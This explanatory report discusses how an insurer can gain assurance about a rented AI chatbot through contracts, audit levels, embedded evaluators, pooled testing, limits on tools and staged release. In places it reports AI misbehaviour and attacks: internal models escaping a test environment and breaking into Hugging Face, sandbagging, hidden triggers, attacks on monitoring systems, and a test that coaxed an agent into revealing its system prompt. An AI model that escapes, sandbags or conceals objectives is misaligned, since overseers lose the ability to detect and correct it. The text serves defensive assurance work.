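| Logs | Kept throughout the contract; live access optional | Traceability (draft) | An export of its own customers' conversations |
| Incidents | Immediate correction, and word to the buyer | A report within 72 hours (draft) | Notice of incidents that affect its customers |
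| Audit | Once a year, and after a substantial modification | Evaluation by the government (draft) | A copy of any audit report the firm already has |

The right to cancel a contract may be more useful than it seems. Suppose the insurer can cancel without penalty if the chatbot fails the insurer's own regression tests after an update. The insurer can then act on evidence it produces itself, whether or not the vendor admits that anything has changed.

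A vendor can pass on only the information it receives from the model developer. Vought acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information available depends on what the original developer is willing to share. The GSA draft tries to solve this by making the main contractor pass specific duties down to four kinds of supplier, from the firm that trained the model to the one that delivers the finished product. The insurer can ask its vendor which of these promises the developer has made to the vendor. If the developer doesn't notify the vendor of changes, the insurer can't rely much on the vendor's promise of 30 days' notice.

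A contract can't provide results from a test that nobody ran. If a vendor never checked for data leakage, it has no report to give the deployer, and compensation after a leak doesn't make a customer's address private again.

### Relying on an auditor

An auditor can examine material that a developer would never send to a customer and then publish a conclusion. How much that conclusion is worth depends on what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge this. The table applies them to an insurer that rents the audited model. The dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment soon after the proposal appeared in January 2026.

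| Level | Time and access | What the insurer could rely on | What could still be wrong | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions through an API, with filters on and off | Standard tests found no glaring problem | The auditor took most of the company's statements on trust | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | The company ran the sampled tests as it described, on the model now in service | Problems outside the samples, or deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
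| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and training data | Most serious gaps and later changes would come to light | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Even determined cheating would come to light quickly | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

AAL-2 would make the biggest difference to the insurer. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that it found no sign in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the developer's other published results are right. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, so the insurer no longer has to take the whole system card on the developer's word. The auditor also uses access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging,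 and confirms that the audited model is the one customers receive.

No level covers the insurer's own system prompt, policy documents or filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that a finding can go out of date within days or weeks. As with a system card, the insurer should compare the audited version and settings with the ones it uses.

The proposal's cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A small insurer can't afford such an audit, and having the developer pay for one audit is less wasteful than having every customer buy its own. But the auditor then depends on the company it is judging. New York's hiring audits showed that a paid audit may reveal little when the client controls publication. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial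 ties and would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, it would also require someone other than the audited company to pay.

From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety-framework requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Like the laws in California and New York, it covers catastrophic risks, so an audit needn't cover wrong answers about burst pipes. The insurer might still learn something about how seriously its supplier takes its own rules.

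### Evaluators inside the developer

An evaluator who works at the developer's offices can ask staff there about a surprising result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts to give outsiders this kind of employee-like access.

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave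 much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not unfavourable findings, from a report, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions.

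Much of this work is about how developers use AI themselves, which has little to do with an insurance chatbot. However, one recommendation is for evaluators to check for deception and similar behaviour throughout a model's development, when they can see training environments and internal versions that no customer can reach. A published report on this would give the insurer better evidence about hidden objectives than anything it could collect itself. But the early visits were short and narrow, and neither produced such a finding about a model that deployers rent.

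### An outside review of the insurer's own system

The insurer may also want an independent opinion on the parts it built. In the method from Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, an outside expert interviews people at every stage, from the managers who wanted the system to the people it affects. Each group has a set list of questions. The expert then examines the data, models and test results, rates each stage against a table of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations.

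This combines an audit of an organisation's procedures with an audit of its technology, which specialists usually keep separate. For example, the interviews might reveal that nobody at the insurer reads the override figures, and the tests might show that the chatbot does badly on lapsed policies. The materials are public, so the insurer could also use them to review itself or a vendor.

The method is promising but new. The researchers ran both trials themselves, and the six experts they interviewed gave opinions on the method without trying it in their own organisations. The expert would also face the same limits as the insurer, because they can't learn how another company trained the model by interviewing the insurer's staff.

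### Testing together

Singapore has made its 2025 testing pilot permanent. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes projects of up to three months, each ending in a published case study or report. The scheme covers applications, not the underlying models, and taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval.

Other deployers can copy the published methods. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of City Developments' internal system in which the testers exploited the system's tendency to be helpful. They gave it partly correct versions of its own system prompt and tool calls, then watched whether it corrected the mistakes or filled in the gaps. The insurer could try this in an afternoon. The results transfer much less well than the methods, because a system that protects a property company's hotel revenues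 may still reveal a policyholder's address.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority runs a scheme called AI Live Testing for financial firms that are ready to use AI in their business. An insurer could use it to learn what kinds of evidence its regulator wants to see. To qualify, an application has to add something new to what the organisers already know. An ordinary insurance chatbot might not, especially after the first few have taken part.

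Deployers can also pool what they find, which helps most with rare faults. Suppose a chatbot product used by insurers makes a dangerous error once in 50,000 conversations. An insurer with 20,000 conversations a year has about a 33 per cent chance of encountering the error in a year. Ten insurers of that size would together expect four cases and have a 98 per cent chance of at least one. If they shared reports, all ten could fix the problem once any of them noticed it.

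Pooled test results need more care. If ten insurers each run 300 independent tests on the same product and it passes all 3,000, the upper bound on its average failure rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This holds only if they all use the same version with similar settings. An insurer with unusually confusing policy documents could still have a much higher failure rate than average. Firms may also hesitate to tell competitors about their mistakes, so a trade association could collect the reports and remove the names.

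### Limiting what an undetected fault can do

Even with help from others, the insurer won't be able to rule out every hidden fault. But it can limit the harm, because a faulty model can harm customers only through what the chatbot is able to say and do. For example, the insurer can't prove that the model contains no planted trigger, but if the chatbot has no way to send money, a trigger can't make it pay a fraudster.

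IMDA builds its advice on agents around this idea. A deployer considers how bad an error would be, including whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone could undo its actions. The deployer also considers what makes errors more likely, such as a complicated task, freedom to choose the steps, or contact with untrusted websites. IMDA counts it as an added risk when the deployer can't see how a third-party agent works. If the vendor doesn't offer features such as logs of tool calls, IMDA suggests looking for another product, building one, or narrowing the use, for example by keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

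Limits work best when ordinary software enforces them, because the model's output can't change them. A cleverly worded invoice might override an instruction in the prompt never to pay more than $200. A payment system that rejects anything above $200 and stops after 50 payments a day limits the loss to $10,000 a day, however badly the model behaves. The insurer can test this limit fully by attempting a $201 payment and then a fifty-first payment, but it could never test the model's behaviour as thoroughly.

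One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that sells business software and replaced its own IT help desk with an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. It then divided the requests into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
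|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user agrees; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting codes | Find the likely cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

The method is easy to copy, and it gave Dayos much of the benefit of automation without letting the agent near its most sensitive systems. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the tiers worked. The first tier looks too permissive. Dayos treats the actions in it as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing the password back won't recover any files the impostor has copied. The insurer should ask whether it can reverse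 the consequences as well as the action.

Staged release limits the number of people a fault can reach before anyone notices it. Singapore's GovTech introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025, at first only for its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It used that period to build central logging and is now extending access to other agencies. Staff found the constant approval requests tiring, so GovTech let them run the assistants in isolated environments where some commands need no approval.

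All these limits make a system less useful, and they don't prevent every harm. A chatbot with no tools can still wrongly tell a customer that a burst pipe isn't covered. To guard against such errors, the insurer has to restrict what the chatbot may talk about or have a person check its answers. If neither is practical and a mistake could do serious, lasting damage, the insurer shouldn't deploy the system.

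### When the vendor says no

Suppose the insurer wants to buy a ready-made claims chatbot, and the vendor declines to share its safety test results. The results may be bad, but the vendor may also have promised its suppliers confidentiality or run no tests. The insurer should first ask whether a report exists, and whether an employee could read it at the vendor's office under a confidentiality agreement. It should also ask which model the chatbot uses and whether the vendor has fine-tuned it. The vendor reveals very little by answering these questions, and once the insurer knows the model's name, it can at least read the developer's system card.

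If the vendor won't answer even these questions, the insurer should probably buy from another vendor. If the vendor names the model but keeps its results private, the insurer can decide separately about each task the chatbot would do.

| Task | What the insurer can find out itself | What stays unknown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about cover | The error rate on its own questions | Very rare errors and planted triggers | Launch in stages, with no refusals of cover |
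| Opening a claim | Whether the claim appears correctly in its records | Behaviour in unusual cases | Launch, because a handler can correct or close a false claim |
| Proposing a refusal | The error rate on settled claims | Mistakes that the reviewers also miss | Allow only if a handler confirms each one |
| Paying a claim | How it responds to known attacks | Attacks and triggers that nobody has tried | Leave the payment tool disconnected |

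The insurer could begin with a tenth of its 1,700 monthly conversations and have handlers read all 170, which would take about 14 hours at five minutes each. They would look above all for dangerous errors, such as a promise of cover that the policy excludes. If they found none in the first month, the upper bound on their rate would be about 1.8 per cent. That may be low enough to justify offering the chatbot to more customers, but handlers would still need to read a sample.

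The insurer would decide differently if the same vendor offered its life insurance pricing tool on the same terms. The insurer would have to wait decades for outcomes to check the premiums against, and a person asked to approve each premium wouldn't know the right premium either. Without the vendor's results for different groups, the insurer should turn the tool down. In the EU, it could ask again once the high-risk rules apply and the vendor has to declare the tool's accuracy.

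### What a small firm can manage

Audits and negotiated contracts are mostly practical only for large companies. An insurance broker with six employees can't pay $300,000 for an audit, and a software company won't rewrite its terms for one small customer. Much of the broker's AI will also come built into common office software, which even the US government's draft clause exempts.

Testing is more feasible. The Starter Kit is meant for businesses of any kind, and the AI Verify Foundation offers two software toolkits, AI Verify and Project Moonshot. The toolkits require technical skill, but a broker without it can still type 50 questions from old emails into a chatbot. If 200 brokers use the same product, their trade association could commission one set of tests. If the tests took 100 hours, the upper end for many projects in Singapore's pilot, each broker's share would be half an hour.

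Small firms also have less to check. If the broker's chatbot handles 40 conversations a week, one person can read them all in under three and a half hours, whereas the insurer reads only a sample. The broker can also easily limit what the chatbot does by choosing a product that doesn't connect to its payment system, or by switching that feature off. A firm that can't spare those hours can have the chatbot draft the replies staff would otherwise write, then have staff correct and send them.
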